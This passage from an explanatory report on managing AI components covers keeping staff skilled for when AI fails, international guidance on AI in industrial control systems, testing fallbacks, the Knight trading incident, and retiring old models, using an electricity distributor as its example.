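Working without AI to keep a skill can make results worse, and in medicine this can harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. They suspect that this figure overstates the benefit, because doctors in the trials may have done worse than usual without AI. But if it is right, doctors who work unaided to stay in practice will find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 100 colonoscopies than they would have with AI.

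The main expense of practice for control-room staff is their time. If 20 operators each practise for two hours a month, at $150 an hour, the distributor spends $72,000 a year. If practised operators would save it $500,000 in a serious failure, the training pays for itself only if such failures happen at least once every seven years or so. For a component that fails less often, or whose failure does little damage, the distributor could reasonably let operators lose the skill and rely on a tested fallback. For example, operators don't need to be able to forecast demand by hand if a program that uses last week's load works well enough.

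The fallback must not fail for the same reason as the component it replaces. If the new metering system has stored average loads instead of peaks, a fallback that reuses last week's figures will be wrong too. A second rented language model may run in the same data centre as the first, so one outage could stop both. Someone also has to recognise when to switch, so losing the ability to recognise a bad forecast is riskier for the company than losing the ability to forecast by hand.

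### Guidance for industrial control systems

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It gives voluntary advice on using AI in *operational technology*, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with Australian and other partners.

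Operators should make sure that every process that uses AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and set thresholds for when it does. They should define a known good state so that they can tell when to restore a backup. Their emergency plans should include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI, and their inventory should list the AI components and whatever relies on them.

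The agencies advise operators to consider, before buying an AI product, whether an established technology would do the job. Contracts should specify when the operator can switch off a product's AI features, and buyers should ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the supplier. The agencies also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

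CISA and its partners warn, as Bainbridge did, that staff may lose the manual skills they need when AI fails. They recommend teaching staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, temperature sensors or their own senses. They also want people involved in critical decisions, but advise caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it.

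The guidance doesn't specify how often operators should rehearse a fallback, but regular tests make it more likely to work when needed. Suppose the distributor's fallback breaks about once every two years, for example because a file format changes or a password expires, and nobody notices until they next try to use it. If the company tests and repairs the fallback once a year, there is about a 21% chance that it will be broken when a failure occurs at a random time. Testing every three months reduces the chance to about 6%. If nobody has tried the fallback for five years, the chance is about 92%.

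Rehearsals carry risks of their own. In October 2011 Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using the data by mistake when trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and fixed the affected system. The SEC criticized it for not asking more broadly whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, as one did ten months after the exercise.

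The distributor could begin by switching off the crew scheduler for an afternoon in mild weather, keeping it ready to restart, and recording how long the planners took and what information they lacked. The planners should also practise on the records of a past storm, because a mild afternoon won't show whether they could cope with a January storm. Managers would learn more from the dates and results of these exercises than from a written procedure.

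### Removing a component for good

Rollback requires a company to keep old versions, but keeping them on live servers is risky. Knight got into trouble because its live servers still held an old function, Power Peg, that an incoming order could start. If engineers keep an old model in an archive, and have to install and test it before it can run, they can still recover it without the risk that something will start it by accident.

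Removing a system can take years. Cohn's *Convivial Decay* describes nine months of fieldwork, around 2010, with the engineers and scientists who ran a spacecraft orbiting Saturn. The spacecraft had launched in 1997, and the team planned to let it burn up in Saturn's atmosphere in 2017. They would have less money and fewer staff for the last seven years, so they had to decide which systems to stop maintaining. Cohn calls their work *repair-into-decay*, meaning repairs that help a system reach its planned end without breaking down early.

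The lead engineer for ground software found it hard to convince managers that old software needed attention. She listed the small programs that teams had written for themselves over the years. Officially, these programs were not essential to the mission, but there were hundreds of them, and they held the larger systems together. As a test, she moved one file to a new file-sharing system, and when she asked in a meeting whose work this had affected, everyone raised a hand.

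The team also gave up some of the access controls that stopped people from interfering with one another's work. When colleagues tried to find an arrangement that would not break, the lead engineer told them that some tools should break and stay broken, so that people would stop depending on systems the team could no longer maintain.

Cohn's fieldwork ended years before the planned finish, so it doesn't show how well this approach worked. Letting software break would be reckless in a control room, but the distributor could try a milder version before it retires the fault-risk model, by blocking access to the table of scores for a morning and seeing who complains. The purchasing analyst who uses the scores to order transformers may open her spreadsheet only once a year, so the engineers should also check a full year of access logs.

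The spacecraft had an end date, whereas an AI component can stay in service for as long as it produces plausible output. An engineer who removes it takes the blame if something breaks, while the burden of keeping it is spread over many people and years. Other models may also need its output. For example, the fault-risk model uses the demand forecast as an input, so engineers would have to retrain that model before they could remove the forecaster. The old way of working may no longer exist, and the people who knew it may have left.

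A component can still affect the data after it is removed. If the distributor retires the fault-risk model, its maintenance records will still reflect inspections it chose using the model's rankings. Anyone who trains a replacement on those records needs to know this, so the company should archive the old rankings with the model. The company may also need the rankings to explain why nobody inspected a transformer that later failed.

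The distributor could set a review date for each component when approving it. On that date, the department that uses the component would have to justify keeping it, given the cost of its upkeep. If no department does, the engineers could switch it off for a trial period that includes a winter peak, and delete it from the live servers only if nobody has needed it.
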